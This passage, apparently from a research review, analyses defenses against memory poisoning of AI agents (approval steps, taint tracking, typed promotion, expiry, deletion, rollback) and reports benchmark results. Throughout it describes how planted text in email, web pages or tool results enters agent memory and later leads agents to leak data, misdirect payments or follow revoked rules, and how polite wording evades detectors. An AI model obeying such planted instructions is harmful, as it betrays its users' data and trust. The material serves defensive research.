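| List of saved facts | 85, 74 | Not tested | 0, 54 |
| Mem0 | 80, 94 | 10, 76 | 5, 66 |
| Searchable conversation history | 85, 99 | 5, 89 | 5, 71 |
| Recent history | 100, 86 | 5, 75 | 0, 57 |

Both restrictions worked well against the attack, and the few remaining successes may not have involved memory. An assistant with no memory also leaked the data 5% of the time, possibly because the malicious email was still in its inbox.

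The averages don't show how much the results varied by task. When the searchable history held only the user's messages, the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. A user who had worked out a training plan with the assistant would have to start again. With Mem0, however, two kinds of email task improved by 42 percentage points, which Das and colleagues attribute to a less cluttered memory. When the assistant stopped saving anything once it had used the inbox, it failed every task that relied on information from a session in which it had read email, but its results on other tasks barely changed. That may suit someone who rarely needs such information, but an assistant used mainly for email would forget most of its work.

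Storing only the user's messages also requires a memory writer that can separate them from everything else. The researchers didn't test this rule on the list of saved facts because the assistant's own model writes that list, and an injected instruction could influence what it writes. The rule wouldn't stop the prefilled marketing prompts that Microsoft found either, because they arrive as the user's messages.

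### Approval by the user

Idan Habler, one of the researchers behind MemoryTrap, told Help Net Security that companies should require explicit authorization for AI memory, as they do for secrets and essential system settings. For a personal assistant, the user is the obvious person to give that authorization.

The main objection to requiring user approval is that people may approve requests without reading them. Approval multiplies the write rate by the chance that the user approves a planted entry. The attack in the earlier illustration succeeded about 38% of the time overall. It would still succeed about 30% of the time if users approved 80% of planted entries, but only about 2% of the time if they approved 5%. The value of the defense therefore depends almost entirely on how carefully users review requests.

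A careful user may not know what to answer either. A request to save "Accounts are copied to an outside auditor" doesn't show that the agent will one day use this to choose who receives an invoice. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from a memory alone whether it needs checking, because that depends on the action it will support. It adds that a check is worthless if no result could change what the agent does. This is a good reason to ask when the memory is about to be used and the consequence is visible, and to ask only about actions that matter.

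*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent store outside content but keeps it from the model that plans and calls tools. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and returns only a reference to what it finds. Before the main model can read the value or use it in a sensitive action, the software shows the user the exact value, its source and the original request. The paper's machine-checked proof establishes that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it for that tool. The proof covers only the user's permission, so an approved value may still be false.

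Jiang and colleagues tested this design on the Trojan Hippo attack, with a simulated user who approved everything. The attack succeeded in 10% of cases with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weak evidence for the design, because the attack also failed on that model without any defense. But Kimi K2.5 had leaked data in 80% of cases with two ordinary types of memory, so keeping untrusted text away from the main model seems to help even if nobody reads the requests. The researchers have not yet tested attacks adapted to the approval step or measured how much effort real people would put into it.

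No attack succeeded in tests where language models approved the requests. The effect on task success depended on which model did the approving. Kimi K2.5's average task success stayed at 91% when it approved its own requests, but fell to 71% when one small model approved them.

Asking less often might encourage people to read each request, but each approval then permits more. In PerMIT, an approval remains valid for later tasks that use the same value and tool. Someone who approves an address for a newsletter has also approved it for an email with an invoice attached. Louck's design avoids this by making each approval valid only once, but it interrupts users more often. Jiang and colleagues propose sharing approvals between users, so that an entry needs no further confirmation once enough people have accepted it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user 2.36 approvals on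 average, or 38%. The saving depends on people making mostly independent mistakes. If many would accept the same convincing lie, sharing their approvals would spread it to other users.

### Review before the memory is frozen

A company can instead have an expert check the memory once, before anyone uses the agent. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried this with agents that operate Microsoft Office through its screens and menus. Each agent practiced on 50 tasks and wrote down what it learned. Experts then corrected or deleted false entries and froze the memory, so the agent could read it but no longer add to it.

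With OpenAI's computer-use model, the success rate on 36 PowerPoint tasks rose from 25% without memory to 47% with the unchecked memory and about 53% with the corrected one. Most of the gain came from having a memory, since the correction added only about two successful tasks. The correction may have mattered more for a weaker model, which went from 0% to 40% on Excel, but there were only ten Excel tasks.

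To test security, the researchers gave the agent 60 malicious instructions, one at a time. Two automated steps, which summarize the agent's work and discard suspicious wording, kept out 47. Human reviewers found and removed the other 13, including a rule never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A reviewer who misses up to about one in five malicious instructions could plausibly still find all 13. The test counted an instruction as stored only if the saved text was within two single-character changes of the original, so any that the agent paraphrased wouldn't have counted, and the automated steps may have let through more than 13. The malicious text came from the person using the agent, and the published examples are openly reckless. A reviewer would have a harder time spotting a wrong account number in an otherwise normal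 entry.

Review took about 8.4 seconds per entry with software that highlighted doubtful phrases, compared with 72 seconds in a spreadsheet. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in constant use might still produce too many entries to review, perhaps thousands a day. At 8.4 seconds each, 3,000 entries would take seven hours. Freezing the memory avoids that daily work but stops the agent from learning anything new about its user. It suits shared know-how, such as how to use PowerPoint, much better than it suits a personal assistant.

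### Taking permissions away

Removing an agent's permissions altogether is a blunter restriction. In tests by Zha and Wang, preventing the agent from sending messages stopped the infection from spreading but not from persisting, and preventing it from writing files did the reverse. Only removing both permissions stopped the infection completely, but that also stopped the agent's normal work. The paper gives yes-or-no results without the number of trials, so it doesn't show how much removing each permission slows an infection.

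Zha and Wang conclude that permissions are the wrong thing to control, because they can't distinguish legitimate use from malicious use. The user may well want the agent to write to a file and read it later. The danger is a write followed by an exposed read and then a harmful act.

### Four places to break the sequence

The RTW-A defense breaks that sequence at a different point for each kind of stored text. Every control is in the software around the model, so the model doesn't have to detect an attack.

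Files that define the agent's identity, policies or basic rules are sealed, which means the agent cannot write to them and only a signed update from an administrator can change them. Sealing would have blocked the changes that AgentWorm made to AGENTS.md. It would not stop a program outside the agent, such as the installation script in MemoryTrap, unless the operating system also protected the files. Users would also lose the convenience of asking the agent to update its own rules.

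Other long-term memories need typed promotion. Summaries, notes and outside content first go into a candidate store, which never loads automatically. A candidate c moves to trusted memory only if it passes every part of this test:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

A memory entry must fit a fixed format, come from an approved source, apply only within its permitted scope, claim no more than a set level of authority and expire after a limited time. The model can propose an entry but can't approve it. Free-text instructions for the future, commands, changes to permissions and rules about contacting outsiders fail the format check.

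For ordinary files, the control applies when the agent reads them back. The software marks a file as tainted if its content came from an attacker or another outside source, or from an agent that had read such content. It then follows the rule

Tainted(f) ∧ R^↑(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny

where R^↑ is a read that exposes the text to the model, and HighCap means that the agent still has its high-risk powers. Those powers include sending messages, running commands and writing to files that load automatically. Reads that don't expose the text, such as a format check, are still allowed.

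Some outside content has to reach the model. For example, an email assistant must read email. When the model reads outside content, the software marks the agent as contaminated. The agent can still summarize, classify and analyze text, but the software denies high-risk actions or asks for approval. It lifts these restrictions after the agent's context is reset or after a check by something other than the model.

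These controls would have stopped the attack in which the support agent saved a hidden line from a troubleshooting page. Reading the page would have contaminated the agent, but it could still have explained the fix to the employee. If the agent had tried to save its note as a trusted memory, the note would have failed the format check. If it had saved the note as an ordinary file, the file would have carried a taint label, and the next session couldn't have read it while able to send data outside.

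### What the theorem assumes

Zha and Wang's theorem covers any number of agents and files. It says that if the software checks every exposed read, keeps taint labels permanently and removes high-risk powers from contaminated agents, then no text from an attacker can complete the whole sequence. In symbols,

¬∃ f, t_w, t_r, t_a : W^τ(f, t_w) ∧ R^↑(f, t_r) ∧ A^H(t_a) ∧ t_w < t_r < t_a

where W^τ is the write of the attacker's text and A^H is the high-risk action. The formula records only the order of events, but the theorem concerns actions that the text could have influenced.

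The proof has two cases. If the text is already in a file, the file is tainted, and the software blocks agents with high-risk powers from reading it. If the text arrives directly from outside, the agent becomes contaminated, and the software blocks the high-risk action. Anything a contaminated agent writes is also tainted, so if the agent copies the text into a new file, the first case applies.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. The second control would be enough by itself, because reading a tainted file also contaminates the agent, and a contaminated agent can't take the final step. The practical benefit of refusing the read is that the agent keeps its powers for other work. The result is still useful as a list of what developers must get right, but it is hard to tell whether meeting those conditions is practical in a real system.

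One condition is complete mediation, meaning that no exposed read or high-risk action can bypass the checks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested six defenses, and only removing the agent's memory-recall tool disrupted the attack consistently. Models that could search the same documents another way bypassed even that defense. A developer using RTW-A would have to find every such path and check again whenever the agent gained a new tool.

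The other restrictive condition is treating everything a contaminated agent writes as tainted. An assistant that reads email every morning would be contaminated every morning, and its notes would be tainted too. A new session would restore its powers, but it couldn't use them while reading those notes. To use its powers and its notes together, it would need the notes to pass promotion or some other outside check.

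Das and colleagues tested a similar rule, and their results give some idea of how much such rules limit an assistant. Theirs couldn't send email in any session in which it had opened the inbox or retrieved a tainted memory. No attack succeeded, but two of the seven kinds of task failed completely. One was replying to an email when the user had already supplied everything the reply should contain. With the searchable history and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average task success fell from 99% to 71%. RTW-A might lose less, because it can ask for approval instead of refusing. But the proof covers only refusal. If the user approves the attacker's action, the sequence is complete, so the guarantee again depends on people reading what they approve.

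Zha and Wang applied RTW-A to only one of their three systems. They report that it blocked the attacks they had demonstrated and did not disrupt normal work, but they give no task success rates and have postponed publishing how much it slows the agent. Their test supports the design but doesn't show whether people would accept the restrictions.

### False values in the right format

A format check can keep instructions out of memory, but it doesn't verify that a value is true. If a field holds a supplier's account number, an attacker's number passes the check as well as the real one. Once promoted, the entry counts as trusted, and the theorem no longer restricts it.

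How much a fixed field limits an attacker depends on the values it permits. If a food preference can only be "vegetarian", "vegan" or "none", an attacker can do little more than cause the wrong dinner order. A field for an email address lets the attacker enter any address. Fixed fields therefore work best when every permitted value is fairly harmless. For addresses and account numbers, most of the protection comes from checking the entry's source, which again depends on recording that source correctly.

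Limiting the length of entries is a poor substitute for giving them a fixed format. Das and colleagues limited each entry to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the length of typical successful attack emails. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time against the list of saved facts, the same rate as without the limit. It succeeded 20% of the time against Mem0 and 30% against the searchable history.

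Some false values are easier to catch at retrieval than before storage. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a check before storage tests whether the content is dangerous, while a check at retrieval can assess how far to trust it compared with the other matching entries. The second assessment is sometimes possible when the first isn't. Fixed fields should make the comparison easier, since a program can detect two different account numbers for one supplier more reliably than a contradiction between two paragraphs. No comparison is possible if the false number is the only one on file.

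Fixed fields can also make a claim look more certain than the user intended, as some agents' notes did in the PASB benchmark. If a user says they might be allergic to nuts, the agent could record "nuts" in the allergy field, and the entry would have an approved source and the correct format. Developers could add a field for how certain the user was, but they would have to foresee the need for it. Zha and Wang accept that typed memory is less expressive than free text and consider this a reasonable tradeoff for safety.

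## The view that memory should expire

Expiry would remove a false entry even if it had the right format, an approved source and no suspicious wording, because deleting entries by age doesn't require anyone to recognize the attack. If every entry from a web page lasts 30 days, a page that the agent read in January can't influence it through those entries in June.

Forgetting can take four forms. With a fixed lifetime, the software removes each entry after a set time. OpenClaw's sandbox is an extreme case, since it discards every change when a session ends. With decay, an entry's trust score falls as it ages until the search stops returning it. Deletion on request removes entries when a user or operator asks, so somebody must first suspect that something is wrong. Rollback returns the whole memory to an earlier saved state, so the operator needs to know roughly when the poisoning happened.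 Only fixed lifetimes and decay work against an attack that nobody has noticed.

### How copies outlive the original

A lifetime has less effect if the agent copies an entry before it expires. As an illustration, suppose a search returns a poisoned entry in 5% of sessions, and the agent writes a fresh copy half the times it sees the entry. Each copy gets a full lifetime of its own. Over a lifetime of L sessions, the chance that the entry returns at least once is

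1 − 0.95ᴸ

and the average number of copies it leaves is

R = L × 0.05 × 0.5

| Lifetime | Returns at least once | Copies left per entry (R) | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 sessions | 51% | 0.35 | 100% |
| 40 sessions | 87% | 1.00 | 100%, eventually |
| 90 sessions | 99% | 2.25 | About 14% |

When R is below 1, each generation of copies is smaller on average than the last, so the line dies out. With the 14-session lifetime, the original and all its descendants total about 1.5 entries on average. With the 90-session lifetime, the line usually survives unless the first few entries happen to leave no copies.

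R depends on how many sessions a memory lasts, though developers usually think of lifetimes in days. An agent that handles ten sessions a day would go through 140 in a fortnight, which raises R to 3.5. A startup file is worse because it loads every session. If the agent made a copy in half of its sessions, any lifetime longer than two sessions would let the number of copies grow.

These figures assume that every session has the same independent chance of retrieving an entry, and that copies behave independently. Real requests cluster by topic, so an entry about invoices might be retrieved five times in one week and then not for months. Copies with the same wording also tend to be retrieved together. The threshold is therefore a rough guide to how short a lifetime should be.

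A stronger rule gives each copy the expiry date of the original, so all the copies expire together. An injected instruction can still outlast that date if the agent reads the outside source again, as in *Zombie Agents*, where the stored instruction sends the agent back to the attacker's page. Each visit then creates a new original with a new expiry date. The rule also requires a record of which earlier entries each entry came from, so that the software can pass on the right date.

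A summary that inherits its expiry date must expire with the first of its sources, which can be soon. Suppose each source has from 0 to 90 days left, with every value equally likely. A summary of 20 independent entries would last 90/21, or about 4.3 days, on average, and a summary of four would last 18 days. The software could instead rebuild the summary from the remaining sources, but it would have to do so often.

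An agent can lose a lot of knowledge this way. In the LinEra experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, forgetting 1% of conversation turns cut the agent's question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8 when its memories were summaries of whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when each memory covered four turns. The researchers measured both drops before the system rebuilt any memories.

An entry can also lose an end date that was in the original text. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poisoning and repair, gives the example of a supplier's document with a planted payment instruction that is valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date. On July 13 it pays an invoice to an account that is no longer valid. A separate date field set by the software would survive this rewriting, but the software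 would still need a way to choose the date.

### Expired entries that still come back

An expiry date does nothing unless the software checks it when the agent reads from memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. Several of these can mark an old fact as invalid but keep it for the record, and the paper examined whether the agent would still receive it.

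The experiment used nine scenarios, each with a revoked rule that allowed a harmful action and a current rule that prohibited it. In one, an old policy let the company send personal data to outside vendors, and its replacement prohibited this. The agent queried memory with an ordinary question, read the results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each ran every scenario ten times, for 810 trials per configuration.

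The study's results are relevant to expiry because expiry relies on the same check. In Mem0, the researchers marked the revoked text with an expiry date. The study didn't test memory poisoning, since the revoked text came from the organization itself, but one scenario was close to an injected instruction because the text directly ordered the agent to grant access. Agents obeyed it in 64% of trials.

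With its default settings, Mem0 withheld every record whose expiry date had passed, and no agent chose the unsafe action. When the researchers turned off only this filter, Mem0 returned the revoked rule in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. Graphiti did the same with its default settings. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent then chose the unsafe action.

| Defense | Graphiti | Mem0, filter off |
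|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| Prompt tells the model to ignore outdated facts | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Check on the chosen action | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Search returns only records not marked revoked | 0 | 0 |

The prompt helped little because the model received the text of both rules without the mark showing which was current. Search ranked the rules by similarity alone, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked rules came first because their wording was more absolute. The check on the chosen action did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked rules, which a real product might not have.

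The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too broad, since Mem0's default filter worked whenever a record had an expiry date. The systems were less reliable at marking rules as revoked themselves. Given ordinary text that contradicted an earlier rule, Zep marked the old rule as revoked in six of the nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. Mem0, LangMem and cognee marked none and kept both rules. Zep also hid the mark from applications, so developers couldn't filter by it. These failures are an argument for fixed lifetimes, because the software can set an expiry date for every entry without detecting a contradiction.

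The researchers then tested another form of the copying problem, in which an agent saves its own decision. They used Graphiti and followed only the runs in which the first agent had chosen the unsafe action. When they stored that decision as an explicit new record, later agents chose the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs, even though the filter hid the revoked rule. The new record had no mark, so the filter let it through.

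Graphiti's normal memory writer limited the damage by keeping only 12% of these decisions, and the later rate was 8 to 13%. But a filter that worked perfectly on the original rule failed on what the agent wrote after reading that rule. Giving the decision the same expiry date as the rule would deal with this, if the decision kept its link to the rule.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that don't mark old records. It looks for returned facts that contradict each other and withholds the older one. An early version used search rank to guess which fact was older. On one system, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0 to 100%. The final version keeps both facts unless it has dates for them. On Zep, it reduced the number of trials with unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810.

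### Trust that fades with age

Decay avoids a sudden cutoff. Suppose an entry's trust score halves every 30 days and the search ignores anything below 0.5. An entry that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 30 days, while one that starts at 0.6 lasts about eight days. The starting score therefore determines how long an entry lasts, and an attacker's entry that gets a perfect score will stay in use the longest.

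This weakness appeared in the health-record study by Sunil and colleagues, published in January 2026. Their defense scored each candidate memory from 0 to 1, using checks on the safety of its code, its relevance and whether its answer was correct. It also looked for phrases typical of the attack, such as an instruction to use one patient's record in place of another's. It stored only entries that scored high enough. At retrieval, the software lowered the scores of older entries, dropped those below a threshold and ranked the rest by similarity and trust. The researchers expected attacks to succeed less often over time as the scores of poisoned entries fell.

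The agent received 101 attack queries in each of two runs. With GPT-4o-mini, the defense considered 23 candidate memories, none of which scored above 0.4. It rejected them all, including the harmless ones, so memory stayed clean but the agent learned nothing. Only two of the attack queries reached a decision at this stage, probably because an earlier filter had stopped most of the others.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defense accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were poisoned and 28 were harmless. The rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40. In a simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the software would have kept every poisoned entry.

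Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, because a strict one loses useful memories and a lenient one lets attacks through. That is true in general, but their two runs don't measure this tradeoff, because they changed the model between runs and not the threshold. Calibration wouldn't have helped in the second run either. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have accepted the same 82 entries, and a threshold above 1.0 would have rejected the harmless ones too. Their other suggestion, checking claims against a database that the attacker can't alter, addresses the problem more directly.

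Neither run shows whether decay works. In the first, there was nothing in memory to decay, and in the second, no entry had decayed enough to matter. The researchers also didn't compare the defense with and without decay, so their hope that the memory would recover on its own is untested.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also finds that attackers can manipulate trust scores based on content, and proposes capping the scores according to the entry's source. With decay, the cap would shorten the lifetime of a persuasive entry from an unknown website. In the illustration, a cap of 0.6 would cut its lifetime from 30 days to about eight.

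Some systems base retention on use as well as age, which can help an attacker. Lin and colleagues warn that rules favoring recent or frequently used entries may keep poisoned ones and discard legitimate ones. In the *Zombie Agents* attack on a retrieval store, the poisoned entries were designed to match as many requests as possible, so they would look like some of the agent's most useful memories.

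### Deletion on request

An operator who suspects poisoning can ask the agent to repair its memory instead of waiting for entries to expire. *MemSecBench* poisoned agents in 310 cases and then asked them to repair their memories, using the same request each time and without identifying the planted content. The tests covered 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model.

When the poisoning had succeeded, the agent removed or neutralized the planted content in 86.3% of cases, averaged over the combinations. It kept all the legitimate memories it was supposed to keep in only 62.5% of cases, and did both in 56.1%. The test is strict, since losing a single required memory counts as a failure. Even so, a user who checked only that the bad entry was gone would often not notice that something useful had been lost.

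Repair rates varied widely with the agent software. With the A-MEM memory system and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw fully repaired 88% of poisoned cases, while another agent, Hermes, repaired 21%. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Deleting the right entry may still leave its content elsewhere. Lin and colleagues list conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, distilled lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where it can survive. In *AfterDeleteBench* (October 2026), Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues measured how much a summary can preserve. They gave an agent a made-up secret code, summarized its memory, deleted the original record and then asked for the code directly.

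Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, returned the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. An agent that had not seen the code never produced it. The summary in this test was the original records joined together, so it contained the code. A summary that leaves out detail might preserve less.

A second experiment removed every complete copy of each code. The memory held the code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62 to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for the deleted text would have found nothing. When one part was missing, no model recovered the whole code, but the models often still revealed the other parts.

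Saving that answer made the code easier for Qwen to recall later. Of the 76 cases in which Qwen had recovered the code, it gave the code again in a new session in 64 when the researchers saved nothing, and in all 76 when they saved the answer. Saving the answer had little or no effect on the other two models. A filter that blocked the exact code from being saved again stopped the new copy but left the old summary in place.

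When Saleh and colleagues instead deleted every summary derived from the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, no model recovered any code. Their software tracked every source of each summary. Real systems may not, and a planted instruction could survive as a vague lesson with no exact phrase to test for.

### Returning to an earlier state

Rolling memory back to a saved state avoids the search for entries derived from a poisoned one. If the saved state is older than the first poisoned write, it can't contain anything derived from that write. Lin and colleagues describe ChronoMem, which lets an operator find and restore a snapshot of the whole memory without a record of how each entry arose.

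But the operator has to find a clean snapshot. Suppose a system saves its memory every Sunday and keeps four copies. If the poisoning happened on a Wednesday ten days ago, the last clean copy is from the Sunday before, and restoring it loses almost two weeks of legitimate memories. If it happened six weeks ago, all four copies contain the poison. Operators therefore need to keep snapshots for longer than a poisoned entry is likely to go unnoticed.

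Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back information the user has since deleted, or a permission a company has withdrawn. Lin and colleagues want the software to apply later deletions and access changes to the restored copy. The problem of descendants could recur here, because the snapshot may contain summaries of the deleted information.

Selective repair is meant to preserve more of the good work. One method that Lin and colleagues describe follows the links from a faulty memory to later actions, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest. It recovered better and more efficiently, but some faults returned. Another method restores a clean earlier state and replays later events without the bad content, which works only if the system can reproduce those events reliably. Neither method can recall an email or reverse a payment.

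### Attacks that act early and facts that matter late

An attacker can act before the entry expires. In the illustration, even a 14-session lifetime leaves a 51% chance that the entry returns, and one return may be enough to send a customer list to a stranger. An entry in a startup file can take effect in the next session. Expiry protects better against attacks that have to wait. The planted text in *Trojan Hippo Bench* stayed dormant for 100 sessions before the user mentioned a sensitive topic, so a lifetime of less than 100 sessions would have removed it before then. The attacker could respond by choosing a more common topic.

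Attackers can also repeat the attack. If entries expire after 14 days, someone who can email the user every 14 days could replace each poisoned entry as it expires. If each email succeeded 90% of the time, the memory would be poisoned about 90% of the time. Expiry still makes the attack harder to sustain, because the attacker must keep a page online or keep sending messages, and each new attempt gives a filter another chance to catch the attack.

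A drawback for users is that true information expires too. Facts such as an allergy or a relative's birthday don't become less true after 90 days, and a user may reasonably expect to mention them only once. The software could ask the user whether to renew an old entry, but this would add to the approval requests that people may not read. It could also let facts from web pages expire sooner than facts the user typed. This would keep more of what users care about if each entry's origin is recorded correctly.

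When each use renews an entry's lifetime, rarely used facts are the most likely to expire. Suppose a company's agent has a note never to restart a certain server during payroll, and the note is relevant in 1% of sessions. With a 90-session lifetime, the note has about a 40% chance of expiring before its first use, compared with 1% for the poisoned entry with a 5% retrieval rate. With a 14-session lifetime, the chances are 87% and 49%. A renewal rule meant to keep useful memories would therefore be more likely to keep the poisoned entry than the safety note.

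Losing true memories could also make later attacks easier, because a new false entry would compete with fewer true ones. Such competition weakened the attack in the experiments by Sunil and colleagues. If A-MemGuard's stored lessons about past attacks expired too, the agent could fall for the same trick again.

Developers could exempt safety rules and security lessons from expiry. They would have to base the exemption on who wrote the entry, because an attacker could easily present a false instruction as a safety rule.

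## What shared tests say about the disagreements

Most researchers have tested their own defense against attacks they chose, which makes competing views hard to compare. Benchmarks that put several defenses, models or memory systems through the same test are more useful. They provide evidence on three disagreements: whether a filter can recognize poisoned memories by their content, whether the design of the memory matters more than the filter, and how large the drawbacks of protection are.

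### Can a filter recognize poison by its content?

MPBench, released in June 2026 with *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, covers four ways text enters an agent's memory. The agent may obey a direct instruction to save something, follow a general rule in its system prompt about what to save, summarize a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure called a skill.

The benchmark has six classes of attack. Three have a strong signal, meaning that the raw text contains something suspicious: an open command to remember something, a command that takes effect when the user says something like "yes", and a claim repeated so often that the summarizer treats it as important. The other three have a weak signal: a false fact that meets the agent's rule for what to save, a made-up record of a past success, and a task that leads the agent to write a harmful step into a skill.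 In one weak-signal example, a network guide describes re-entering a password at the attacker's site as standard procedure.

The researchers ran 3,240 attack cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They report an average attack success rate of 50.46%, but this covers only the write stage. An attack counts as successful if the memory afterward contains the attacker's instruction in any wording. The retrieval success rate (RSR) averaged 41.05%. It is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behavior in a later session on a related topic, so it covers the use stage as well as the retrieve stage.

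Multiplying the two averages gives about 21%, which is not accurate for either agent. Multiplying the rates for each class of attack and then averaging gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. These figures may be too low for email, Slack and web pages, because the researchers supplied that content in a labeled block and told the agent not to trust it.

They also tested four defenses built to detect ordinary prompt injections, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The table shows the percentage of texts each defense flagged.

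| Detector | Strong signal | Weak signal | Harmless text | Weak signal, adapted | Harmless text, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

Every detector missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. The paper's conclusion that these attacks are indistinguishable from legitimate content is too strong, though. Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of them, so some of the texts must have had recognizable features. Those features may be specific to this benchmark, and tests on other attackers' texts would show whether the improvement holds for them too.

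False alarms are a problem even for PromptArmor, the best of the four. If 10 out of 10,000 texts were poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about seven of them at its overall detection rate of 67.7%, but it would also flag about 100 harmless texts.

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, published in July 2026, shows how much detection can depend on tone. Its attack, GhostWriter, arrives in an email or calendar invitation. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios, each in a commanding version and a polite one that described a false fact or made a request. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the commanding texts and 6% of the polite ones. Both versions had the same harmful goals, so PromptArmor was mostly detecting the commanding wording. DataFilter caught none of the texts in either version.

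The paper's own defense, AM-Sentry, asks what an entry could do. In its strictest setting, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on seven points. The software rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 on vulnerability, which is low if the entry could redirect messages, permit unauthorized actions or leak information. For the rest, it calculates

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

where C is the average of the scores for source trust and sensitivity, and N is the average of the other four. It rejects entries with F below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first one.

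Without a defense, about 98% of GhostWriter's texts entered memory. The strictest setting let in 15% of the polite texts on average across three models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. The formula gives little weight to the source. An entry from an unknown outsider scores 0 for source trust, but it still passes, with an F of 0.7, if it scores 1 on everything else. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the vulnerability score. This is good evidence that a capable model can often judge what an entry might be used for, even when it can't tell whether the entry is true. But the model may have considered the sender when it gave that score, and the researchers didn't test attackers who knew the checklist.

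Content checks are also less effective when no single entry is harmful. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called *MemPoison* (separate from the attack of the same name) and found that write-stage filters mainly stopped openly harmful entries. Entries that caused harm only when retrieved together, or only after a trigger, were harder to stop, and no family of defenses covered every stage. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) adds that a hijacked plugin with write permission can produce normal-looking entries with valid signatures, which defeats both anomaly checks and signatures.

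A better experiment would pair each planted entry with a true one in nearly the same words, such as a fake change of address from a stranger and a real one from a colleague. Each filter would judge the pairs with and without source information, while an attacker revised the planted text after every rejection. If filters caught most of the planted entries without source information, and rarely flagged the true ones, the case for inspecting content would be much stronger. If they needed the source to tell the two apart, the result would favor checking provenance.

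### Does memory design matter more than the filter?

Hermes and OpenClaw used the same model in MPBench, so the gap between them suggests that agent design matters a great deal. Hermes saves more readily and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. According to the paper, OpenClaw's model had to call a search tool to read its memory, although OpenClaw's documentation describes a file that loads at startup.

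Hermes stored 64.5% of the false facts and OpenClaw stored 8.3%. PromptArmor, the best filter, caught 42.5% of all weak-signal attacks. If it had screened the texts for Hermes and caught the same share of the false facts, Hermes would still have stored about 37% of them. Switching from Hermes to OpenClaw would therefore have helped more against this kind of attack than adding the filter.

MemoryDojo, released in November 2026, compares more designs. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. They added one planted text to a tool result, usually in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks. They also had a language model revise the text for each memory system, using separate practice tasks and an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. They then tested the revised texts on three other models. The table shows the percentage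 of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, when all tasks came from one type of work.

| Memory system | Luna, original text | Luna, tuned | GPT-5.4-mini, tuned | DeepSeek V4 Flash, tuned | GLM-5.3 Flash, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
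| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |

With tuned texts, Graphiti had the lowest rate on all four models and Mem0 the second lowest. The system with the highest rate varied by model. It was Letta with Luna, Memora with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, and A-MEM with GLM. Letta's rate ranged from 4.9% to 46.3% across models, so the model can matter as much as the design. With GPT-5.4-mini, Letta returned some of the planted text in 82% of later tasks, but the agent rarely followed it.

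The ranking also depends on what the memory already holds. In the runs that began with many harmless conversations, the attack on Letta failed and Memora had the highest rate, at 5.3%. These results compare complete packages, including their default settings. For example, A-MEM returned at most five notes per search, while Mem0 could return 20 facts.

Graphiti had a lower rate even though its agents completed more of their tasks. With tuned texts and Luna, they completed 81%, compared with 54% for Letta and 61% for A-MEM. But in the runs with earlier conversations, Graphiti correctly answered 70% of questions about those conversations, compared with 77% for A-MEM. Its search may miss some useful details as well as the planted ones.

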